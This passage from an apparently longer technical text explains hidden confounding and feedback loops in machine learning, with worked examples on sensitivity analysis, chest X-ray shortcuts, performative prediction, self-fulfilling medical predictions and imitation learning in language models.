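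The bias can also be smaller than the bound, because the exact formula has one more factor, ρ², the squared correlation between the errors that the omission causes in the outcome model and those in the weights the estimator puts on the input. Suppose very fit people walk a lot for pleasure and very ill people walk a lot on doctor's orders, so that X = C² + N, while the equation for fitness stays the same. Health now accounts for two thirds of the variance in walking, and the bound is about 1.6. But there is no bias, because people who walk any given amount are as likely to be in good health as in poor health.

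Only S² comes from the data, and the analyst has to supply the other two terms. Covariates that help to explain the outcome make S² smaller, and covariates that explain only the input make it larger, which is one reason why adjusting for the distance to the station did harm earlier. The analyst can assume the worst about C_Y² by setting it to 1, which raises the bound in the walking example only from 1 to 1.22. R always needs a limit, because the bound grows to infinity as R approaches 1. This fits the earlier variant in which health was the only cause of walking and the data were compatible with any effect.

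An analyst who guessed both terms correctly would conclude that the effect of walking lies between 1 and 3. Two of the models that fitted the walking data equally well have effects of exactly 1 and 3, so no method could narrow the range without more information. Chernozhukov and colleagues prove more generally that if the residuals are normal with constant variance, one can always construct a confounder that fits the data and reaches the bound.

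They also recommend reporting a robustness value (RV). A confounder cannot reduce the estimate to zero if it accounts for less than this share of the unexplained variance in both the input and the outcome. For the walking data, the value solves 1.5 × RV²/(1 − RV) = 2², which gives 77%, ignoring sampling error. Health accounts for 50% of the variance in walking and 67% of the unexplained variance in fitness, so someone confident that no confounder could reach 77% would correctly conclude that walking improves fitness. But the bound covers only confounders. The same data also fit a model in which fitness causes walking and walking has no effect on fitness, and a high robustness value is no evidence against that model.

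### Choosing plausible strengths

Chernozhukov and colleagues illustrate the choice with the 401(k), an American retirement savings plan that people can join only if their employer offers it. In 1991, eligible people had $19,559 more in net financial assets than ineligible people. Adjusting for income, age, education and other covariates with double machine learning reduced the difference to $9,002. However, employers that offer a plan often match employees' contributions, and the data do not include firm characteristics.

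Matching contributions went up to 5% of salary. The researchers assumed that the hidden characteristics explain as much of the variation in assets as three years of maximum contributions would, or about 4% of the unexplained variance. For eligibility they assumed 3%. Under these assumptions, the bias is at most $4,196, so the effect lies between about $4,800 and $13,200. After allowing for sampling error, the lower limit is still positive, at about $2,500, and the robustness value is 5.4%.

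Another way to choose the values is benchmarking. The analyst removes a recorded covariate, measures how much explanatory power the models lose, and asks whether a hidden variable could plausibly matter as much. A hidden variable as strong as income could overturn the 401(k) result, but one a quarter as strong could not. Chernozhukov and colleagues consider the stronger case implausible, because it is hard to imagine an unrecorded feature of a firm that influences people's choice of job more than income does. They also note that ρ did not exceed ½ for any recorded covariate. Using ½ instead of 1 would halve the bias.

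Older methods for binary treatments limit how much the confounder could change any person's odds of treatment. Such a limit can be hard to defend. If the confounder is health, and health is normally distributed and affects the odds through a logistic curve, a few people will have health extreme enough to break any finite limit, however weak the confounding. The bias depends only on averages, so a limit on every individual assumes more than necessary. An analyst who does believe such a limit can convert it into a bound on C_D². For example, if the confounder at most doubles or halves anyone's odds, and the treatment has the same effect on everyone, C_D² is at most ⅛.

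*Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (Bach, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) describes how the travel company Booking.com studied whether adding an extra to a hotel booking, such as a taxi or a rental car, causes customers to make more bookings over the next six months. An experiment could not force customers to take taxis they didn't want, so the analysts used records of more than 20 million trips. The obvious hidden confounder is loyalty, since loyal customers may both buy more extras and come back more often. The company records membership levels, but these reflect loyalty only partly.

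The published figures come from simulated data, to protect confidentiality, so the true effect is known to be 0.070 additional bookings per customer. Double machine learning estimated 0.123, with a 95% interval from 0.107 to 0.139. Bach and colleagues then assumed that hidden loyalty was as strong a confounder as the membership variables, which gave a lower bound of 0.084, or 0.071 after allowing for sampling error. The true effect is slightly below even the second figure, so the assumed confounding was probably a little too weak. The analysis still got the sign right, and 0.071 is much closer to the true effect than 0.123.

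With the real data, the analysts also assumed a confounder as strong as all the company's measures of loyalty combined, and the lower bound on the effect became negative. They and the company's experts judged such a confounder implausibly strong and concluded that the effect was positive. Sensitivity analysis made the disagreement more precise, since a sceptic has to argue for a particular strength of confounding. But the conclusion still depended on the judgement of people inside the company.

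Exposure in the Facebook trials depended on predictions that the platform updated continually and did not keep. These predictions may well have mattered more than any single recorded feature. This is a reason to be careful with benchmarks, which are more convincing when the analyst knows how people came to receive the treatment and has recorded the main reasons.

### Combining small trials with large records

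Pooling a small trial with a large set of records barely reduces the bias, as the 400 lottery records in the walking example showed. Using the trial to estimate the bias works better. Suppose the effect of walking depends on age in a complicated way, while confounding inflates the estimated effect by the same amount at every age. The records then show the complicated pattern, and the trial is needed only to estimate the one number to subtract from it. If the bias varies with age in an equally complicated way, the records help much less.

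*Conditional Average Treatment Effect Estimation Under Hidden Confounders* (Aloui, Dong and colleagues, 2025) combines observational records with a trial for which only the treatments and outcomes are available. A hospital may be unable to share patients' details for legal reasons, or an old trial's paper files may never have been digitised. The method trains one neural network to generate an artificial confounder and another to predict each patient's outcome with and without treatment. The predictions must fit the observational records, and their distribution over all patients must match that of the outcomes in the trial.

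In one example, the true effect averages −8, but comparing treated and untreated patients gives about −6.9 because the hidden confounder makes treatment more likely and improves the outcomes of treated patients. Matching the trial's distribution brought the predictions closer to the truth, but it cannot always identify which patients benefit. If half of the patients gain from a drug and half lose, the trial's outcomes may be the same whether the young or the old gain, so predictions of which group gains still depend on the confounded records.

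Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Level Decision-Focused Causal Learning for Large-Scale Marketing Optimization*, developed a system for Meituan, a Chinese food delivery company that distributes discounts within a budget. The main model learns from a large set of records of past discounts, which show how each customer responded to the discount they received but not how they would have responded to the others. The system fills in the missing responses with a mixture of the main model's own predictions and those of a model trained on a randomised trial. Another network adjusts the mixture to maximise the revenue that the resulting allocation of discounts would bring in, as estimated from the trial data.

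Meituan now uses the system in several marketing programmes, and it significantly outperformed earlier methods in online experiments. Those experiments measured the quality of the company's decisions, which could have improved even if the system misjudged the effect of a discount on individual customers, as long as it ranked the customers well.

### Recording what the algorithm could have shown

Chatbots and many recommendation systems already choose their outputs partly at random. For example, a language model usually gives two different answers when asked the same question twice. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, treat each interaction with such a system as an experiment on one person. To use these experiments, the developer also has to record at least one item that the system could have shown but did not, and how likely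 that item was to appear relative to the one the user saw.

Suppose a chatbot receives equal numbers of questions about homework and about relationships, and gives factual answers to 80% of the homework questions and 20% of the relationship questions. Without a factual answer, people with homework questions stay for 10 minutes on average and people with relationship questions stay for 4. A factual answer shortens any visit by one minute. Users who get factual answers then stay for 7.8 minutes on average, and the rest stay for 5.2. A model trained on these records would wrongly predict that giving factual answers makes visits longer.

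Now the developer generates a second answer to every question without showing it, and keeps only the cases in which one answer was factual and the other was not. In these cases, whatever the topic, the user was equally likely to see either answer. The users who saw the factual answer therefore asked the same mixture of questions as those who saw the other one. The first group stayed for 6 minutes and the second for 7, which gives the correct effect of −1. The developer doesn't need to record the topic or know that it matters.

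When the system picks between two items with unequal probabilities, the analyst weights each case by the inverse of the probability of showing the item the user saw. Some language model providers report these probabilities. If a provider doesn't, the developer can estimate them by generating more answers with the same model, prompt and amount of randomness. The alternative must also have had a real chance of appearing, which excludes the runner-up in an auction that always shows the highest-ranked advert.

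The estimate measures the effect of factual answers as the chatbot produces them, so if those answers also tend to be longer or colder, it includes the effects of length and coldness. Athey and colleagues argue that a company deciding whether to steer its system towards factual answers needs this combined effect, because those answers would have the same other features. A psychologist who wants to isolate the effect of facts would need a different experiment. The estimate also covers only people for whom the two answers differed, so it excludes users who would have received a factual answer either way.

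### Predicting long-term effects

Confounding remains a problem for large online platforms even though they run tens of thousands of experiments a year, because most of these experiments last a few weeks at most and companies care about what happens over months or years. A common solution is a surrogate index, a model that predicts a long-term outcome, such as use of the service in six months, from short-term measures such as clicks and return visits. The experiment gives an unbiased estimate of how a change affects the short-term measures. But if the model is trained on observational records, confounding can bias the estimated long-term effect.

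*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The participants broadly agreed that this bias is to be expected. For example, people with plenty of free time use a service more both this week and in six months, so a change that raises this week's use need not raise later use by as much as the records suggest. The report cites a 21-month experiment in which the music service Pandora varied the amount of advertising. Observational methods, including some with rich controls and instruments, often gave biased estimates of the long-term effects, and some estimates had the wrong sign.

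Even so, two organisations reported that decisions based on such an index usually agreed with decisions based on the true long-term outcome. A biased prediction can still lead to the right decision. For the walking campaign described earlier, the model predicts a rise of 2 when the true rise is 1, so a city that launches every campaign with a positive predicted effect will still decide correctly. It will decide wrongly if it requires a rise of at least 1.5. The participants also warned that most tests of these indices have too little data to detect serious failures, and that the confidence intervals are too narrow because they leave out confounding.

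Most participants preferred to learn the index from past experiments, by relating each experiment's long-term effect to its short-term effect. Confounding can return even here, because by chance one group in each experiment will contain slightly healthier people, who both walk more and are fitter. If many campaigns had no effect at all, the chance differences in fitness between their groups would still be about twice the chance differences in walking. Let v be the variance of the campaigns' true effects on walking, and w the variance of the chance differences. A regression across experiments then gives a slope of

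(v + 2w)/(v + w),

which is 1.5 when v and w are equal. Larger experiments reduce w. Another remedy is to split the participants in each experiment into two halves and use the effect on walking in one half as an instrument for the effect in the other. The chance differences in the two halves are independent, so with enough experiments the slope comes out at 1.

This requires at least as many long experiments as there are short-term measures in the index, and many companies have too few. The experiments also have to resemble the change in question. One participant gave the example of a platform that finds a link between use on day 7 and use on day 60, and then starts sending everyone a notification every seven days. Use on day 7 will rise, but the old link will no longer apply.

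The participants found that complicated indices often do no better than measuring the outcome of interest over a short period. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. There are exceptions, especially when a change affects the quality of what people see. When Facebook removed several quality rules, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years.

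## Failures in medicine and in systems that shape their own data

Researchers can sometimes trace a medical model's error to a particular arrow in the causal graph. The best-documented cases involve chest X-rays.

### X-rays that reveal the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained and tested neural networks on 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They measured performance by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with pneumonia than to a random patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

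| Training images | AUC on new images from the same source | AUC at outside hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 0.750 | Mount Sinai 0.695, Indiana 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | NIH 0.717, Indiana 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | Indiana 0.815 |

Three of the five drops are statistically significant. The other two are for Indiana, where only 39 images showed pneumonia.

The model trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined images, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's, about the same as the models trained on one hospital. The combined AUC was higher because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. Ranking the images by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, gives an AUC of 0.861. A network trained to identify the hospital was correct for more than 99.9% of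 the images from these two systems.

In the causal graph, the hospital has an arrow to the image, through its scanners and software, and an arrow to pneumonia, through the patients it admits. Pneumonia also has an arrow to the image, through the lungs. Diagnosis should use this last arrow, but ERM uses every path that improves its predictions. Labelling may also explain part of the difference in disease rates, because Mount Sinai images were labelled positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

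At these rates, the odds of pneumonia are about 43 times higher for a Mount Sinai image than for an NIH image. A model can correctly apply this factor at those two hospitals, but it gives the doctors no new information because they already know where they work. If a third hospital had scanners like Mount Sinai's but patients like the NIH's, the model's predicted odds could be about 43 times too high.

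To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues assembled training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at those hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The rise is clear, but the fall is less certain because the confidence intervals for the two Indiana results overlap.

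Training a model for a single hospital does not necessarily solve the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

A shortcut can also be useless even if it works in every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which shows up on the X-ray, so the condition affects the image through its treatment. A model that relies on drains may score well at every hospital yet miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients.

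### Detecting COVID-19 from the edges of the picture

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays almost perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that these groups had taken the positive images from one source and the negatives from another. They built a similar dataset, with positive images mostly from figures in scientific articles and negative images from the NIH. Their network had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from these sources and 0.76 on images from Valencia in Spain. When they trained on the Valencian images instead, the AUC was 0.995 in Valencia and 0.70 on the first dataset, even though the positive and negative Valencian images came from the same region.

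They then edited images to find out which features the network used. Technicians place a marker on an X-ray to show which side is left or right, and the style of the marker differs between sources. When the researchers put the marker from a positive image on a negative one, the predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Putting the negative image's marker on the positive one lowered its predicted probability only to about 99%, so the marker was not the only feature the network used.

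In this graph, the source has an arrow to the image and almost completely determines the label. This makes it nearly impossible to adjust for the source, for the same reason that adjusting for health fails when people of equal health all walk the same amount.

Testing at an outside hospital can miss such shortcuts. A network can recognise a patient's sex on X-rays from either dataset, so if more men than women have COVID-19 in both, relying on sex will improve the external results too. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of the disease.

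*Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) reports a similar drop in AUC, from 0.96 to 0.63. It also points out that some groups took their comparison images from children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients were over 40 on average. A model could tell the two sets of images apart by the size of the rib cage.

Better data can prevent some of these errors. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that check a dataset for particular shortcuts. The networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in COVIDx, a dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three datasets could still contain shortcuts that the networks don't check for.

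Training can also discourage a model from using a known shortcut. Hospitals often X-ray very ill patients in bed, with the beam entering from the front instead of the back, so severity affects both the view and the chance of pneumonia. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (Janizek and Erion, 2020) describes a model trained so that its predictions did not depend on the view. It performed better at outside hospitals than a standard model.

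*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) still treats shortcuts as an open problem. It notes that they are not limited to COVID-19 or to particular kinds of network, and that adding data does not necessarily help. It cites earlier studies for this instead of testing current models, so it does not show how often the newest systems rely on shortcuts.

Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, discuss a similar weakness in models that estimate age from molecular data, which often fail on unfamiliar tissues or populations. They stress that age changes the molecules, but the molecules do not change how long an animal has lived. When they applied their model to mice treated with the drug elamipretide, the predicted age fell. The drug may have changed the molecules without slowing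 ageing, just as cooling a feverish patient can lower their temperature without curing the illness.

### Why asthma appeared to protect patients

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home. One model learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Asthmatic patients in the records did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment was highly effective.

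Suppose 20% of asthmatic patients and 10% of other patients would die with ordinary care, and intensive care reduces the risk by three quarters. If every asthmatic patient gets intensive care and nobody else does, the records show a death rate of 5% for asthmatics and 10% for the rest.

Asthma affects the risk of death both directly and through intensive care, so this pattern doesn't require a hidden common cause. If a lottery assigned asthma and hospitals kept the same treatment policy, asthmatic patients would still die less often. The 5% figure correctly predicts how many of them will die under the existing policy. But a hospital that uses it to send asthmatic patients home changes the policy, and 20% of them will die.

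Recording the treatment would help only if some asthmatic patients had received ordinary care. In this example none did, so the records contain no information about the 20%. In a real hospital a few might receive it, but perhaps because they looked unusually well, which would bring back confounding.

The project's neural network was more accurate than its simpler models, but the developers considered it too risky to use. They had found the asthma rule because a person could read it, and they could not tell what similar patterns the network contained.

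### Runtime confounding

Sometimes the records contain everything that influenced past decisions, but the model can't use all of it when it makes a prediction. Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding*, give the example of American child welfare hotlines, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A risk score based on the family's administrative records can help them. The agency also records the call, but its software cannot analyse speech in time for the decision. Other information, such as race, may be available but not permitted as an input.

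The call has arrows to both the decision and the outcome. Suppose that among families with the same administrative record, half of the calls are alarming and half are mild. Without an investigation, a child comes to harm in 40% of the alarming cases and 10% of the mild ones, so the average risk is 25%. Staff have investigated 80% of the alarming cases and 20% of the mild ones. Only a fifth of the uninvestigated cases are therefore alarming, and their average risk is 16%. A model trained by the standard practice, on the uninvestigated cases and using only the administrative record, gives all these families a score of 16%, which is too low because their average risk without an investigation is 25%.

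Coston and colleagues instead use the calls during training and drop them afterwards:

1. Among the uninvestigated cases, train a model to predict the outcome from the administrative record and the call. In the example, it predicts 40% and 10%.
2. Apply this model to all cases, and train a second model to predict its output from the administrative record alone. The answer is 25%.

Their main method adds a correction before the second step. For each uninvestigated case, it divides the first model's error by the estimated probability that such a case would go uninvestigated, and adds the result to the prediction. Suppose the first model predicted 30% for alarming calls instead of the correct 40%. Its average error among the uninvestigated ones would be 10 points. Because these make up a fifth of the alarming calls, each error is multiplied by five, so the correction adds an average of 10 points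 across all alarming calls and restores the 40%. As in double machine learning, the remaining error depends on the product of two models' errors.

They tested the methods on more than 30,000 calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, predicting which families would be offered services if investigated. The estimated squared error was 0.290 for standard practice, 0.249 for the two-step method and 0.248 with the correction. The improvement is clear, but predicting 50% for every family would give an error of 0.25 on a yes-or-no outcome, so even the best model was hardly informative. The estimates also depend on the assumption that race and the allegations in the call were the only confounders missing from the score. In simulations with little confounding, standard practice sometimes did best because it requires estimating fewer quantities.

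Barnatchez, Josey and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Machine Learning for Conformal Prediction of Counterfactual Outcomes Under Runtime Confounding*, extend the idea to prediction intervals and new populations. They assume that the recorded inputs available in both populations explain any difference in risk between them. If, among families with the same administrative record, 80% of calls in another county were alarming, the risk there would be 34%, and the administrative records would not show it.

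### Training on the results of earlier predictions

A thermostat's feedback loop is in the data before anyone trains a model, but deploying a model can create a new one. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. In causal terms, this is the distribution under the intervention do(model = θ).

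Consider a lender whose customers fall into two equally large groups. If everyone pays the same interest rate, 70% of the risky group and 30% of the safer group default. The lender trains a model on these records and uses it to set rates. The risky group now pays more, which causes further defaults, and the safer group pays less. Suppose the default rates are

½ ± (0.2 + 0.25θ),

with the plus sign for the risky group, when the model predicts ½ ± θ. (Apart from the story, this is an example from the paper, with numbers filled in.)

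The first model has θ = 0.2. Once it is in use, the default rates become ½ ± 0.25, or 75% and 25%. Retraining on the new records gives θ = 0.25, which moves the rates to 76.25% and 23.75%. Each round of retraining cuts the distance to the final values to a quarter, and the predictions converge to about 76.7% and 23.3%.

At that point retraining changes nothing, a condition that Perdomo and colleagues call performative stability. The model is perfectly calibrated, since 76.7% of the risky group do default, as it predicts. But the interest rates that the model recommended account for nearly seven percentage points of that figure. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the original framework has no term for the world without the model, so it can't define the effect of deployment. Retraining again at a stable point has almost no effect,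 however large the effect of deployment.

Perdomo and colleagues also define the performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the data it causes. The lender's performative risk is 0.179 at the stable point and reaches its minimum of 0.17 at θ = 0.4, where the model predicts default rates of 90% and 10% and the actual rates are 80% and 20%. These predictions are exaggerated, but their squared error is lower because they make the outcomes less uncertain. A lender who minimised performative risk would therefore cause more defaults in the risky group. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that stable models can be far from the minimum of the performative risk and develops methods for finding that minimum, though reaching it does not necessarily benefit borrowers.

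Retraining does not always converge, but Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if small changes in the model have a small enough effect on the data and the loss function is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves stability under weaker conditions for algorithms with low regret, meaning that over time they perform almost as well as the best fixed model chosen in hindsight.

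### Policing and recommendations

Predictions of where crime will occur affect where the police patrol, which in turn affects which crimes are recorded. Suppose two districts each have 100 drug offences a week, and officers detect a share of each district's offences equal to its share of the patrols. If 60% of patrols initially go to the first district, the records show 60 offences there and 40 in the second. A model trained on these records predicts 60 and 40, the police department allocates its patrols in the same proportions, and the next week's records match the prediction. Any other split would persist in the same way, so retraining on these records cannot show that the districts have the same number of offences. If the department instead sends all its patrols to the district with the higher prediction, no further offences are recorded in the second district.

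Patrols affect how much crime is recorded, the model learns from those records, and its predictions influence where patrols go next. Dividing each district's recorded offences by its share of patrols gives 100 for both, provided both have some patrols. The loop is weaker for crimes such as burglary, which victims usually report themselves. Perdomo and colleagues note that patrols may also deter crime, in which case sending them where the model predicts high crime prevents some of the predicted crime.

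Recommender systems have the same problem with exposure. If a music service plays a jazz track to 900 people and a folk track to 100, and 10% of listeners save each one, it records 90 saves for jazz and 10 for folk. A model trained on the number of saves will recommend even more jazz. Comparing saves per listener removes this error if the two audiences are similar, but they often aren't, because the service determines who hears each track, as Facebook's auctions determine who sees an advert.

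Recommendations may also change what people like. Suppose a listener who enjoyed both genres equally hears mostly jazz for a year and comes to prefer it. A model that predicts this preference is correct, and correcting for exposure won't remove the preference, because it is now real. To measure the service's contribution, its owner would have to vary the recommendations at random over a long period.

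### Accurate predictions that harm patients

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that a medical model can harm patients while its AUC improves. In their main example, a hospital wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer cancer patients because of its side effects. It decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest. Fast-growing tumours shorten life, so the model gives these patients a poor prognosis and they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so they are the patients who would have benefited.

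The paper gives no survival rates for this example, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose half of the patients have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive for six months with radiotherapy but only 20% without it. Among patients with slow-growing tumours, 60% survive either way. When the hospital treats everyone, overall survival is 50% and the model's AUC is 0.60. When the hospital follows the model and withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours, overall survival falls to 40%, but the AUC rises to 0.71 because survival now differs more between the two groups.

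A falling AUC can likewise be a good sign. Suppose 30% of the patients a model labels high-risk and 10% of the others have heart attacks. On the model's recommendation, the hospital starts giving the high-risk group a drug that lowers their risk to 10%. The labels no longer predict who will have a heart attack, so the model's AUC drops to 0.5, even though the treatment worked. If the hospital retrains the model on the new records, it will predict that nobody is at high risk, the same error as in the asthma case. If the hospital then stops the drug, the heart attacks will return, the next retraining will lead the hospital to restart it, and the cycle will repeat indefinitely.

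van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means when the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. A rise indicates harm if the hospital used to treat everyone and now treats only patients with a good prognosis. It also indicates harm if the hospital used to treat no one and now treats those at high risk. In the two remaining combinations a rise indicates benefit. Their proofs cover a single yes-or-no patient characteristic, so real treatment policies will often be harder to interpret. In their simulations, harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1 in some cases without extreme treatment effects.

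In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check would reveal the problem, at least at first, because the model predicts 40% survival for patients of whom only 20% now survive. In the paper's setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment cannot have changed any outcomes, so it was useless for deciding on treatment. But hospitals may respond to poor calibration by updating the model. The updated model would predict 20% survival, and the hospital would keep withholding radiotherapy. The model would then stay well calibrated, and the new records would not show that radiotherapy could have doubled these patients' chance of survival.

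*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar hypothetical case with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If a hospital refused ECMO to patients with a predicted survival below 10%, recipients of stem-cell transplants might lose access to it. Even if the technology later improved enough to save them, the hospital could not find out, because it would have no new data on such patients.

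A prediction can prevent doctors from learning whether treatment would have worked, even when it changes no outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient with a hopeless prognosis and the patient dies, the death fits the prediction whether or not treatment would have worked. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This would weaken the feedback from predictions to training data, but the cases that kept their full weight would include patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction, perhaps because they saw some unrecorded reason for hope. Randomising the treatment or the use of the model is more reliable, where it is ethical.

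### How common these failures are

The cases show how such errors arise, but not what share of deployed models have them. Researchers tend to investigate models they already suspect, and a failure makes a more interesting paper than a model that works. In the main X-ray studies, researchers trained their own networks on existing images instead of examining systems in clinical use. In an article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), DeGrave judged that clinical use of the COVID-19 models was rare or nonexistent. At least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether the hospitals used it for patients or only for research. The developers of the pneumonia models found the asthma rule before it could harm anyone, and the radiotherapy and ECMO examples are hypothetical.

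Published cases could also make these failures look rarer than they are. A hospital will probably notice a model that stops working, but it has little reason to investigate one whose predictions keep coming true. To estimate how common the failures are, researchers would need to sample deployed models without regard to their results and test each one in a way that suits it. They could test an X-ray model on edited images, for example, or randomly assign clinics to work with or without a model that guides treatment and compare the results.

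## Language models and agents trained on recorded behaviour

Many agents learn by imitation. A developer records what skilled people do in each situation and uses ERM to train a model to predict their next action. The model then does whatever it predicts the person would do. A self-driving car might learn from camera images and a driver's movements, while a language model learns from text that people wrote.

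The people whose behaviour was recorded usually had information that the records lack. A trader may have had a tip, and the writer of a web page may have looked something up. Such information affects both their actions and the outcomes, so it is a hidden confounder.

### Two doors

Suppose a room has two doors, and one of them, chosen at random each time, is locked. An expert who knows which door is unlocked always picks it. In the records, the expert picks each door half the time and every choice succeeds. A model trained on these records without information about which door is unlocked will pick one at random and predict with certainty that it will open, but the door will open only half the time.

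Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, use this example with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. When the expert picks the left door, it must be the one that opens, so

P(success | choice = left) = 1.

The model's choice has no connection with which door opens. The back-door formula averages over the two possibilities:

P(success | do(choice = left)) = ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = ½.

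Ortega and colleagues call the error self-delusion, because the model treats its own action as evidence about the world. The arithmetic is the same as for any other confounder, but they describe the error as unrelated to confounding in observational data, presumably because even a perfect model of the expert leads to it if the learner counts its own choices as the expert's.

Experience does not necessarily correct the error. In another of their examples, there are five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the learner plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The probability that machine 3 is the best should fall from 20% to 8%. But if the learner treats its own choice as the expert's, that choice is six times as likely if machine 3 is the best, so the probability rises to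 33% despite the loss. Every further play of machine 3 will also raise this probability, whether or not it pays out.

Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of 20 rounds with this error, and in two of them the learner settled on a wrong machine. In three runs without the error, the learner was mostly playing the best machine by the end.

Language models can have the same problem because they predict each word from text that includes the words they have already written. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In the training data, people who name an author have usually checked, so the text that follows treats the name as correct. The model therefore continues as if Maxwell had written the paper. This may explain some of the false statements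 that language models make, but neither paper measured how many. Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be small when the rest of the text makes the missing information clear.

### Correction and practice

As with other hidden confounders, more records of the same kind do not help, but letting the model act during training does. In the method Ortega and colleagues propose, the model picks a door, and then the expert, who knows which one opens, says which they would have picked. Training raises the probability the model gives to the expert's door, but the model's own pick stays in the history. Since that pick was unrelated to which door opens, the model learns not to treat it as evidence about the door. As with a lottery, ERM is then using data from the distribution under intervention.

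This method needs an expert who is present during training. If the expert went left in a recording and the model goes right, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. The developer can't switch to a recording in which the expert went right, because a different door may have been open that day. This problem remains even if the recordings contain every possible sequence of events.

Douglas and colleagues trained a small model on recorded games in which an expert opens a padlock by setting 15 switches. The correct setting of ten switches was the same in every game, while the other five changed. The experts always knew the full code. The model could learn the ten fixed settings but had to guess the other five, yet it was overconfident that it would succeed.

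The researchers then let the model play, labelled its failures as failures and trained it on these games. Their measure of the gap between the predicted and true chances of success, which is zero when the two match, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model had learned that it might fail, but it still didn't have the code, and its success rate at finding it barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%.

Practice can also correct a related error, in which the hidden variable is how well the recorded players play. In a three-round game, for example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart each round. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time regardless of the later choices, and anything else loses. If the recorded players choose at random, a quarter of those who start with a diamond win, compared with half of those who start with a heart, so two thirds of the winners started with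 a heart.

A common way to get good play from such a model is to have it predict a winner's moves. Here the model starts with a heart two thirds of the time, even though after a diamond it would always choose two more and win. If the developer retrains it on its own winning games, the share of games that start with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5, and approaches 1. Douglas and colleagues prove that such retraining converges to an optimal policy in general, provided the original players sometimes tried every action. In an experiment with noughts and crosses, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, two rounds of retraining raised the model's average score as first player from 0.71 to 0.83.

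Developers already train AI assistants on the assistants' own outputs, and Douglas and colleagues expect this to reduce both errors. They experimented only with small models and simple games, so their results don't show how much of either error remains in a large language model.

### When more information makes the driver worse

Imitation can also fail when the model sees everything the expert saw. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a model that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes.

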